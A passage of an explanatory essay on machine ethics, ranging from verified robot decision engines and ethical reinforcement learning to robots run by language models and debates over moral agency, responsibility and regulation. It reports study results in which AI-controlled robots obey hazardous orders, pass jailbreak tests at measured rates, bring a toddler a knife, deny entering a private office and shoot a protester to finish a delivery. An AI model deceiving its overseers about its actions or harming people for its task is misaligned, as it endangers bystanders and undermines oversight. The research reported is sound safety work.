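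A further calculation showed that the first human never fell into the hole, but the second fell in with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. The proof was correct, since the robot saved everyone it could reach. But its first move had put the second human out of reach, which it could not foresee because its engine simulates only one action at a time.

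Dennis and her colleagues also tested the engine separately from any particular world. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falls in the hole, or the human or the robot has a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 combinations and confirmed, for example, that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same.

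This proof is much more thorough than 33 runs with e-pucks, but it covers only the step from predictions to choice. It leaves out:

- whether the predictions are right
- whether the priorities are good ones, since people set them beforehand
- what happens after the next action
- context, since the engine judges an outcome equally bad in all circumstances
- the original robot's program, which scored actions differently

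The language they used also ranks humans strictly above the robot, so it can't express the view that a robot may come slightly too close to someone in order to avoid its own destruction.

Dennis and Fisher had earlier worked with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster on autonomous vehicles that choose between whole plans. They proved that the controlling program never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical if it has an ethical one, and that otherwise it picks the least unethical plan available. This guarantee depends on the program's information, so an aircraft whose sensors miss the people in a field may land on them without violating it. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) list a later version of this work among systems guided by the rules of the air.

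*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* warns that it may not be possible to verify a system that learns new ethical principles, and that a full proof for a complete, complex machine is probably unrealistic. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes an extension of the method by Ghosh and Smith, who combine deontic logic with verification and apply it to an autonomous drone, allowing for changes in its surroundings. The paper itself proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, not only once the system is complete. This could catch some faults earlier, but someone would still have to write down the right properties.

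### Moral limits on machines that learn by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which actions earn more. It might earn these rewards by doing something wrong. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found two common ways of preventing this. Some researchers add a separate reward for ethical behaviour alongside the reward for the task. Others treat ethics as a constraint, so the agent may be penalised for bad behaviour but is not rewarded for good behaviour. A stricter version requires the agent to behave ethically even while it is learning.

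A separate reward can fail if its numbers are wrong, as can the single score for moral and practical costs that Scheutz criticised. A constraint avoids this problem, but someone has to specify what the agent must never do.

Most of the review's examples are simple. In one, the agent learns to play "vegan Pac-Man", in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. In another, it has to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. The review concludes that in many cases it was hard to see what was specifically ethical about the problem. The method that teaches an agent to avoid ghosts would also work for objects with no ethical significance.

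Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tries to give the agent something closer to moral reasons. In a simulated world, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, where a collision could push them into the river, and people in the river will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent works like this:

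1. It detects morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water.
2. It applies rules that turn facts into obligations. "Someone is in the water" leads to "rescue them", and "someone is on the bridge" leads to "do not push them off".
3. If it can't meet both obligations, it follows the one with higher priority.
4. A "shield" can remove forbidden actions from its options, much as Arkin's governor does, and a separately trained neural network can carry out a rescue.
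5. If it gets something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which reason it overlooked, and it adds a rule or changes a priority.

The agent starts without these rules and learns them from the judge's corrections. In Dargasz's first experiments, it learned them and acted on the resulting obligations. This approach has an advantage over a single reward because the agent can apply the same reason in a new place and cite it afterwards.

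However, the judge in the experiments was a program with fixed rules, so the agent recovered rules that somebody had already written. Human judges would be less consistent. The approach also neglects consequences and their probabilities, which Dargasz discusses as a weakness. She suggests that an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. But anyone who falls into this river will drown without help, so the agent may only have exchanged one victim for another. To judge whether the push was right, it would need to estimate its chances of saving both.

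A different proposal does look at consequences, but concentrates on the worst ones. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) adapt expected shortfall, which banks use to estimate their average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. They give each decision a moral score based on its consequences, the intention behind it, and the principles it upholds or violates. They then train the model to reduce the expected moral shortfall, which reflects how bad its morally worst decisions are.

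Suppose a care robot that gives morphine freely scores +1 on 99 nights and −50 on the one night when it causes a serious overdose, while a cautious robot scores +0.2 every night.

| Robot | Average over 100 nights | Average over the worst 5 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Gives morphine freely | 0.49 | −9.2 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises the average would give morphine freely, while one that limits the shortfall would be cautious. Most patients' families would probably want caution, although it could leave many people in avoidable pain to prevent one rare disaster.

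Aijaz and colleagues applied the idea to models that decide on university admissions and loans, but did not test it on a robot or in reinforcement learning. A learning robot could in principle use the same measure, but it would need moral scores for its actions, and the scores are the weakest part of the proposal. For admissions, the severity of a rejection is the average of the applicant's test score and grades, so the measure treats rejecting a strong student as morally worse than rejecting a weak one. They also used the moral score to relabel the data, so a model that matches the new labels has learned the score and may still be unfair. Their printed formula also needs care, because it adds a threshold that, when low scores stand for bad outcomes, the financial measure would subtract.

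### Physical robots and evaluation in the surveys

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) classified about 50 systems. Around a quarter used a robot, and some of those robots were simulated. About three quarters of the systems needed a person to prepare their input in some way, for example by describing a patient's case to MedEthEx. Few of the publications included source code, which makes it hard for others to repeat the work.

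Over half of the systems had either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Tolmeijer et al. classed the evaluations of Arkin's early work on the governor and the Andersons' eldercare system as informal. Researchers had tested about half of the remaining systems and used formal proofs for the others, so they had compared fewer than a quarter of all the systems with any outside standard.

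Researchers also disagree on what that standard should be. Tolmeijer et al. found tests that used the opinions of ordinary people, the judgments of experts, or the law as the standard, and each has a drawback. Most people in a society can be wrong, as they once were about slavery. Experts disagree with each other. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality, so a robot could lie to its patient repeatedly without breaking the law.

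*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) likewise found no generally accepted test cases. It notes that a machine's ethical effects are easiest to see when people use it in real settings, but that large studies of this kind are expensive. Four years later, the review of reinforcement learning still called systematic evaluation an open problem. *MoralityGym* (2026) offers a benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions, which should at least make them easier to compare.

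Tolmeijer et al. recommend separate benchmarks for each domain, made up of typical cases that experts agree on. These would clearly be better than a handful of scenarios chosen by the system's own designers, but for a care robot, the cases experts agree on are likely to be the easy ones.

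## Can a robot take its norms from a language model?

Winfield's robot got the position of the hole from a motion-tracking system, and MedEthEx could not advise on a patient until someone had scored the case. A robot that runs on a large language model needs much less prepared input. Recent models accept images as well as text, so the robot can work directly from a spoken request and a camera picture. The model has also learned many norms from the enormous amount of text it was trained on. It can usually state that a carer should knock before entering a bathroom and keep knives away from toddlers, although nobody programmed either rule.

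Taking a robot's norms from a language model revives the bottom-up approach, which Wallach and Allen had considered a long way from producing moral judgment. But in several tests from 2026, models that could describe the right behaviour failed to carry it out when they controlled a robot.

### From a request to a movement

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning") monitors the scene and plans the steps. A vision-language-action model then turns instructions and camera images into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November 2026 version of this movement model as the company's most capable. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a trial of both models with Mercedes-Benz, on a humanoid robot called Apollo 2. The planner tracked the workflow while the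 movement model controlled the hands and arms, and 96% of the picking and packing operations succeeded.

General-purpose models can also control a robot without a partner of this kind. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis connected language models to a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding a number on an abacus. The models did much worse at loading a dishwasher, getting only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts between them,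 and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Nine of its top ten systems had come out in the previous three months. Robots controlled by language models are still slow, however. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between commands to the model's reasoning time and to internet speeds, and warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems. A care robot that takes several seconds to respond would be of little help to a patient who has started to fall.

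None of these results concerns norms. For example, a model passes the plant-watering task if every pot gets at least 60 ml and it spills no more than 20% of the water. The results matter here because they make the moral question practical, and because the way a model is connected to the robot limits what its norms can influence. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. In that arrangement, the language model can determine whether the robot hands someone a cup, but if it doesn't account for the coffee being too hot, the controller probably won't either.

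### Rules in ordinary language

A model's norms come partly from its training text and partly from its developers' choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The document uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts by default. The company concedes that a model's behaviour may not always match the document.

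A robot constitution is a set of rules specifically for robots. According to *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, the Japanese announcement of the first Gemini Robotics models, Google's researchers first wrote a constitution inspired by Asimov's three laws and found that it helped a language model choose safer tasks for a robot. They then built a framework that automatically generates rules in natural language from data. People can write their own rules, amend the generated ones, and apply the result to a robot.

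The rules in a robot constitution are written in ordinary language, which the language model can read directly, so they don't have to be put into logical form like the constraints in Arkin's governor. This makes them far easier to change. For example, a nurse could add the rule "do not give a restricted drug without a doctor's approval, even if the patient begs". If the hospital found that this left patients without help at night, the nurse could add "if no doctor answers, call the emergency service".

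But the model also has to interpret what each sentence covers. It may treat a drug as restricted on one night and not on the next, or treat a doctor's general remark last week as approval. A constitution gets around Allen's doubts about writing specific enough rules by relying on the model to interpret general ones sensibly. Generating rules from data can also produce rules for situations that no designer would have thought of, but it will produce none for harms that the data leaves out. If the data consisted mainly of accidents, for example, the constitution might contain many rules about hot drinks and none about humiliating a patient.

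### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google released the robot constitutions together with ASIMOV, a dataset for measuring how safe a robot's actions would be in realistic situations. (A US defence programme for measuring ethical autonomy has the same name.) In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues extended it to ASIMOV-2.0, which tests models for common-sense knowledge about physical safety, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift and that nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child.

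Later versions focus more on what a robot does when it receives an instruction. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and points out when a task is impossible. In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz's robot similarly checked whether it was able to obey a command and whether obeying would break a norm, but it could consult only the norms its designers had given it. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planning model released the same day had become better at following safety instructions and at detecting people nearby.

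The November 2026 version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, uses instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into doing what it should refuse. Google DeepMind reported that its general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes points out that the company did not say the 99.5% was a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, so it isn't clear which attacks the figure covers.

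If the figures are comparable, the improvement is large, from 18 failures in 100 attempts to one in 200. A person who lives with a robot can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 139 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent, because a determined person would learn from the failures. The ASIMOV tests also seem to be mostly about physical danger. That is sensible for a company that builds models for robots, but physical danger is only part of what an ethical requirement covers.

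### Dangerous orders to real robot arms

The research group Robocurve tested, without using jailbreaks, whether AI systems controlling real robots would refuse hazardous instructions. It gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 control of a pair of robot arms and repeatedly told them to do five deliberately hazardous tasks (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, mixing chemicals and putting a screwdriver in a toaster (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*).

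In 300 trials, there were 22 explicit refusals on grounds of safety, and 20 of those came from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each system faced each task 20 times, so one system refused one task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. (The 97% in Downing's headline must count something slightly different, because 22 refusals would leave at most 93%.)

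The doll is weaker evidence than the chemicals or the toaster, because stabbing a doll hurts nobody and a model that recognised it as a doll may have had no good reason to refuse. Language models usually give sound warnings about the chemicals and the toaster when someone asks in writing, so the models most likely did not apply this knowledge to the task they were given.

### Noticing what matters

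Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most moral tests for language models do the hardest part for them, which is picking out the morally relevant features of a situation from everything else. They call this ability moral sensitivity. Test writers keep the details that matter and leave out the weather and the furniture. They also tend to choose loaded words such as "steal" and to end with a question that makes the dilemma obvious. A question like "Is it safe to put a screwdriver in a toaster?" likewise directs the model to the relevant objects, whereas in a kitchen the toaster is one object among fifty.

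They gave six language models a set of short cases and asked for five things:

1. the morally relevant features
2. a weight for each feature, adding up to 100
3. the reason each feature matters
4. an overall judgment
5. any further information that would help

People answered the same questions. Nearly 600 assessors then compared pairs of answers and said which one did each of the five things better, so they didn't need to agree on the right verdict.

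The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier publications, and the second used 12 new ones from an unpublished collection of everyday stories. Kilov and colleagues had the loaded language removed from the new cases and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. A separate group of nearly 600 assessors judged these cases, and moral philosophers also supplied answers.

The analysis gives each model a score β, with the ordinary person's answer fixed at 0. In this kind of model, the chance that an assessor prefers the language model's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). For picking out the relevant features, the published scores convert to these percentages:

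| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat people on the published cases. None did on the new cases, and three did worse than people. Once the features had been identified, the models were about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, which fits the idea that their weakness is in noticing the features. The weakness is smaller than Kilov and colleagues' phrase "a striking reversal" suggests, because even the worst model won 41% of its comparisons.

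The human answers were also better than a typical person's because the researchers chose the best of several for each case, whereas they used each model's first attempt. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, so either training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases or the assessors couldn't tell when it had. All six models are now well out of date. The lasting contribution is the method, which shows how much a test result can depend on who notices what matters in a case.

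### The same situations in text and in a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

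Haiku presumably has the norm about knives and toddlers in both versions of the test, but the norm doesn't help if the model fails to identify the object in the gripper as a knife or the person asking as a two-year-old. Arkin's governor also depended on correct identification, as would a robot built to Malle and Scheutz's specification.

Another result is harder to explain this way. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 simulations, although by the researchers' account it knew or suspected that it had been there. It may have entered by honest mistake, but a failure to see doesn't explain the denial. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures and stress that the rates don't reflect ordinary use. Even so, the gap between the text and robot results is the important finding, because both came from the same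 situations.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tests how language models controlling a robot respond to morally important events unrelated to the robot's task. Each model controls a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun, and receives a picture from the robot's camera at every step. Its only instruction is to deliver a package. In one scene, a protester blocks the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man is beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

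These two kinds of shooting deserve different judgments. Many people think that force, even lethal force, can be justified to save someone from a violent attack, so Gemini's behaviour may reflect a norm that some communities hold, applied with far too little hesitation. No ordinary norm permits shooting a protester to get a package through a door. The models that never fired did better, but 30 runs of a scene can't establish that a model is safe. If a model had a 10% chance of shooting each time, it would still get through 30 runs without doing so about once in 24 attempts:

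0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could make them behave better than usual, or worse if the scene looks like a video game.

### What a language model adds and what it takes away

The main advantage of a language model is the range of situations it can handle. MedEthEx dealt with one kind of dilemma, but a language model can respond to a patient refusing a pill, a quarrel between her and her son, and a stranger at the door, without separate preparation for each. It also supplies the moral vocabulary that Malle's team had been assembling from thesauruses, and it can adjust to context in ways that a fixed list cannot. Before language models, a designer who wanted a robot to know the norms of a library, a boardroom and a beach would have had to collect them from hundreds of people.

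It can also explain itself fluently, which Malle and Scheutz consider essential. This gain is more doubtful, because an explanation helps people correct a robot only if it is true, and Fable's denials show that a model can give a false account of what it has just done. The governor's reports were cruder, but each one correctly named the rule that had blocked the attack.

The main drawbacks of taking a robot's norms from a language model are that its behavior is less consistent and harder to check beforehand. Haiku brought the knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and GPT-5.6 spared the protester in nine of 30 runs. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. Newer models are probably steadier, but a patient's safety shouldn't depend on how her son phrases a request. A software update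 could also change a household robot's norms overnight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra behaved completely differently in the delivery scenes, although in this case the update would have been an improvement.

Dennis and her colleagues checked their consequence engine for every combination of outcomes, though their proof did not cover the robot's perception. Nobody can check a language model's choice for every picture a camera might take, so a robot that relies on one lacks even that partial guarantee.

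One response is to surround the model with other protections. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in another. Some safeguards are physical, such as limits on how hard the robot can push, and others are semantic, meaning that they depend on understanding the situation. This principle is sound as long as the safeguards have different weaknesses. A limit on force might stop a violent blow, but putting a screwdriver in a toaster takes very little force, so only a semantic check could prevent it. If the same model makes and checks the plan, it may well misidentify the same object both times.

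A few dangers are specific enough to prevent with a fixed rule. In the morphine case, a language model would probably recognize the danger of an overdose, but it might accept the son's claim that the doctor has just approved the dose by phone. A cabinet that opens only with the doctor's own code would stay locked whatever the son said. The hospital would then rely on the model for tact and ingenuity and on the lock to prevent an overdose, a version of the hybrid design that Allen proposed. Like any absolute rule, the lock would allow no exceptions, even for severe pain.

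## Should robots be given moral decisions at all?

A locked drug cabinet prevents an overdose without any moral reasoning, and some critics think designers should handle robots' moral problems the same way. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They examine seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for building such agents and reject all of them. They want engineers to build safe robots instead, and propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

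### Is a safe robot enough?

Wallach, Allen and Scheutz have all suggested that moral robots are more or less inevitable because robots will work in places where moral decisions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether a heart attack is likely, but the human operator still makes the decision.

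They also think Scheutz defines morally charged situations too broadly, as any in which the robot's action or inaction could harm someone. If harm includes the theft of personal data, an internet-connected fridge or kettle would need moral reasoning too.

People have always prevented harm from dangerous machines by adding guards and sensors or by limiting where the machines are used. Lawnmowers have blade guards, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would treat unpredictable robots the same way. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this endangers nobody because the program can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that calling a robot "moral" may lead patients to believe that it cares about them.

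The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan wrote the most detailed reply. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A merely safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
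- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her pills.

Even then, they think a robot needs moral reasoning only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued in 2017 that the robot in Winfield's rescue experiment needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan answer that greater capability makes forced choices rarer but cannot eliminate them. A faster robot might have saved both of the other robots, but a robot nurse with one dose and two patients who need it would still have to choose between them.

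In the pain-medication case, a critic could reasonably say that the hospital should install a second phone line and not leave a robot alone with such a patient. This is good advice, and following it would probably cost less than building a moral robot. It fails only when no human carer is available and every phone line is down. The robot then acts on a moral decision its designers have already made.

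Part of the dispute is about what the term "moral agent" covers. Formosa and Ryan's main example is a driverless car that cannot stop in time, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They count the car as a simple moral agent because it applies an explicit principle to a new situation, but a critic could call the same code a safety feature. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), replying to the critique as machine ethicists, use the term even more broadly. They include machines that are only implicitly ethical, which would cover many of the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend.

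### Trust, misuse and moral superiority

Some machine ethicists expect moral robots to win the public's trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what people would be trusting. If people are trusting the algorithm, its workings should be open to scrutiny. If they are trusting the designers, the designers need a code of conduct, and if they are trusting the development process, it needs standards and certificates. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to argue that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them. This is less of a problem than it seems, because patients can't predict a nurse's exact words but can still be confident that she won't steal from them.

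Another reason for building moral robots is that they could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. The example shows how a machine can wrongly restrict a person, but the breathalyser is the kind of simple safety device they favour. It fails because it cannot take the violence into account, so the example is at least as good an argument for giving machines more moral sensitivity as against it.

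Their other example is an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. A robot that refused would put its designers' view of a good life above the user's. One compromise would be for the robot to express concern and then fetch the wine.

A few writers go further and suggest that robots could be morally better than people. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that hardly any humans live as moral saints, "but a robot could". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody could confirm this without an agreed standard of moral truth, and that good moral judgment may require emotions. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on many moral questions, especially in narrow fields such as medical ethics, and that humans also have to make decisions while they disagree. This reply supports the claim that a robot could break agreed rules less often than people do, but not the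 claim that it could settle questions on which people are divided.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, worry that handing moral decisions to machines could also weaken people's own moral skills. Formosa and Ryan answer that this would happen only if such machines became widespread. That is true, but companies that make care robots presumably want them to be widely used.

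The last reason is that building moral machines teaches us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it teaches little about how people reason, since emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation all influence their reasoning. Gips, however, hoped mainly to discover the hidden assumptions in ethical theories. Scheutz and Malle's seven-line derivation is a small success of that kind, because it shows exactly where two reasonable rules and Kant's principle conflict.

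Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show that none of these reasons justifies putting moral reasoning into every robot. Their proposed moratorium is harder to defend. It applies to robots that "claim" to have ethical reasoning skills, so a company could avoid it by marketing the same care robot as "safe".

### Moral entities without minds

The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects to calling any computer a moral agent. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she starts from the usual philosophical account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its outward behaviour. A computer's behaviour affects people, she argues, but the computer has no intentions of its own.

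Johnson argues that computers are not morally neutral, because designers build their purposes into them and users add their own when they operate them. A cash machine that caps withdrawals, for example, reflects somebody's decision about protecting customers. She therefore calls computers moral entities, but she worries that calling them agents will lead people to stop examining the choices of those who made them. In a later article, she and Keith Miller argued that responsibility should stay "tethered to humans".

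The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders define a weaker kind of agent, which need only interact with its surroundings, operate autonomously and adapt. Malle and Scheutz avoid the issue by studying moral competence without claiming that robots have agency. Neither approach refutes Johnson, since a robot could use moral rules very well and still have no intentions in her sense. But her argument doesn't rule out building such a robot. Its main practical consequence is that someone other than the robot should be blamed for any harm it does.

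The computer scientist Joanna Bryson draws the stronger conclusion that people should build robots as tools that serve their owners, and should not make them moral agents. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple robot can apply moral principles and remain a tool. If a robot became conscious, people would owe it decent treatment, but the robots in this debate are not conscious.

### Who is responsible for what a robot does?

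Finding someone to blame for a robot's actions may be difficult. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He considered three candidates who might be responsible when a fully autonomous weapon kills someone, and rejected them all.

The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control choices that the weapon makes from its own experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer. The machine chose the target, but punishing something that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are neither fully under their commanders' control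 nor fully responsible for themselves. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

Formosa and Ryan treat the gap as a practical problem that laws and conventions can solve. A dog's owner, for example, can be liable for a bite without having controlled the dog. For driverless cars, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed a compulsory tax or insurance paid by all users. This would compensate victims but may not satisfy people who want to see an individual punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls this problem a "retribution gap". Such a scheme could work well when a care robot breaks a patient's wrist, but it would be a poor response to a massacre.

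For weapons, a better reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to use them. An officer who releases a weapon with no idea what it will attack acts recklessly, whatever it then does. If the officer knows what it will attack, the ordinary rules of command responsibility apply. Sparrow could answer that this justifies blaming the officer for taking the risk but not for the particular killing, and that signing a form beforehand, as Arkin's responsibility advisor requires, does not make the blame fair. Armies could still avoid much of the problem by using only weapons whose behaviour their officers can foresee. Sparrow's argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that learn during a mission, which Arkin also rejected, than against a robot with fixed rules and a narrow task.

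People may also blame the robot and overlook its makers. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. A robot that apologises and explains itself well might make this worse.

### Does killing by machine offend human dignity?

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and longtime campaigner against autonomous weapons, thinks machines should never decide to kill people. He doubts that they can tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, and he considers it immoral to use a weapon without a clear chain of accountability. He and others also argue that these weapons violate human dignity, because a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth and so treats its victim as an object. Sparrow made the related argument in 2016 that using such weapons expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity.

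This objection would still apply even if Arkin were right that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. That makes it powerful, but anyone who holds it must accept that more civilians might die for the sake of dignity. Many people in a war zone would presumably choose the weapon less likely to kill them.

Landmines and long-range artillery don't recognise anyone's humanity either, which is another difficulty for the argument from dignity. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, concluded in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do so too and the word has several meanings. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Artillery still differs from autonomous weapons because the person firing it can decide not to, a chance nobody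 has once an autonomous weapon selects its own target.

The dignity objection concerns killing, so it doesn't count against a robot that reminds patients to take their pills. Formosa and Ryan accept that the objection may justify banning armed robots outright.

### Good behaviour without a guarantee

In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics cannot guarantee good behaviour, even if engineers become much better at it. Moral values conflict, and every well-known moral theory sometimes gives an answer that most people find unacceptable. A machine also has limited knowledge and computing power, so it will sometimes misjudge a complex situation or the consequences of its actions. Brundage still thought machine ethics could improve behaviour in many cases. He added that even well-behaved machines would not ensure that AI as a whole turned out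 well for society.

Nobody guarantees a nurse's behaviour, but robots may need to meet a higher standard than individual people, even if that standard falls short of a guarantee. A nurse who makes bad judgments harms only her own patients, whereas a fault in a robot's software could in a single day affect every hospital that uses it. Formal proofs help only in part, because they don't cover the robot's predictions.

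Vanderelst and Winfield report a different danger in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, where a small change turned their ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. Any robot that protects people has to predict what would harm them, and the same predictions could be used to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a dishonest manufacturer, a user with access to the settings or a hacker could make such a change.

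The objection is right that ethical robots carry a risk of their own, because the better a robot understands what hurts people, the more dangerous an altered copy could be. Ordinary robots can be misused too, and someone who hacks a driverless car doesn't need it to understand ethics. Manufacturers can reduce the danger from altered robots by restricting access to the settings, checking that nobody has changed the software, and limiting the robot's strength and speed in hardware. Robot constitutions need particular care because anyone who can edit the text can change the rules.

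### What the rules required in late 2026

None of the main laws, policies and standards requires a robot to reason morally. They place duties on the people and organisations that make, sell or use robots, though some also specify how a robot must behave.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who has duties? | What must the machine do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Defense Department | Officials, commanders and weapon developers | Keep to the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask |
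| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No new rules yet | States, under the existing laws of war | Nothing specific |
| US–China statements | No | The two governments, politically | Nothing specific |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, mostly from January 2027 | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Stay within its task and communicate its plans |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages | Providers and users of AI, except for purely military systems | Allow human oversight, if it is high-risk |
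| BS 8611 | No | Designers, makers and users who adopt it | Nothing specific |
| IEEE 7000 | No | Organisations that adopt it | Meet the requirements that the organisation sets |

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon and determine that the use complies with the laws of war, but they need not control it by hand or approve each shot.

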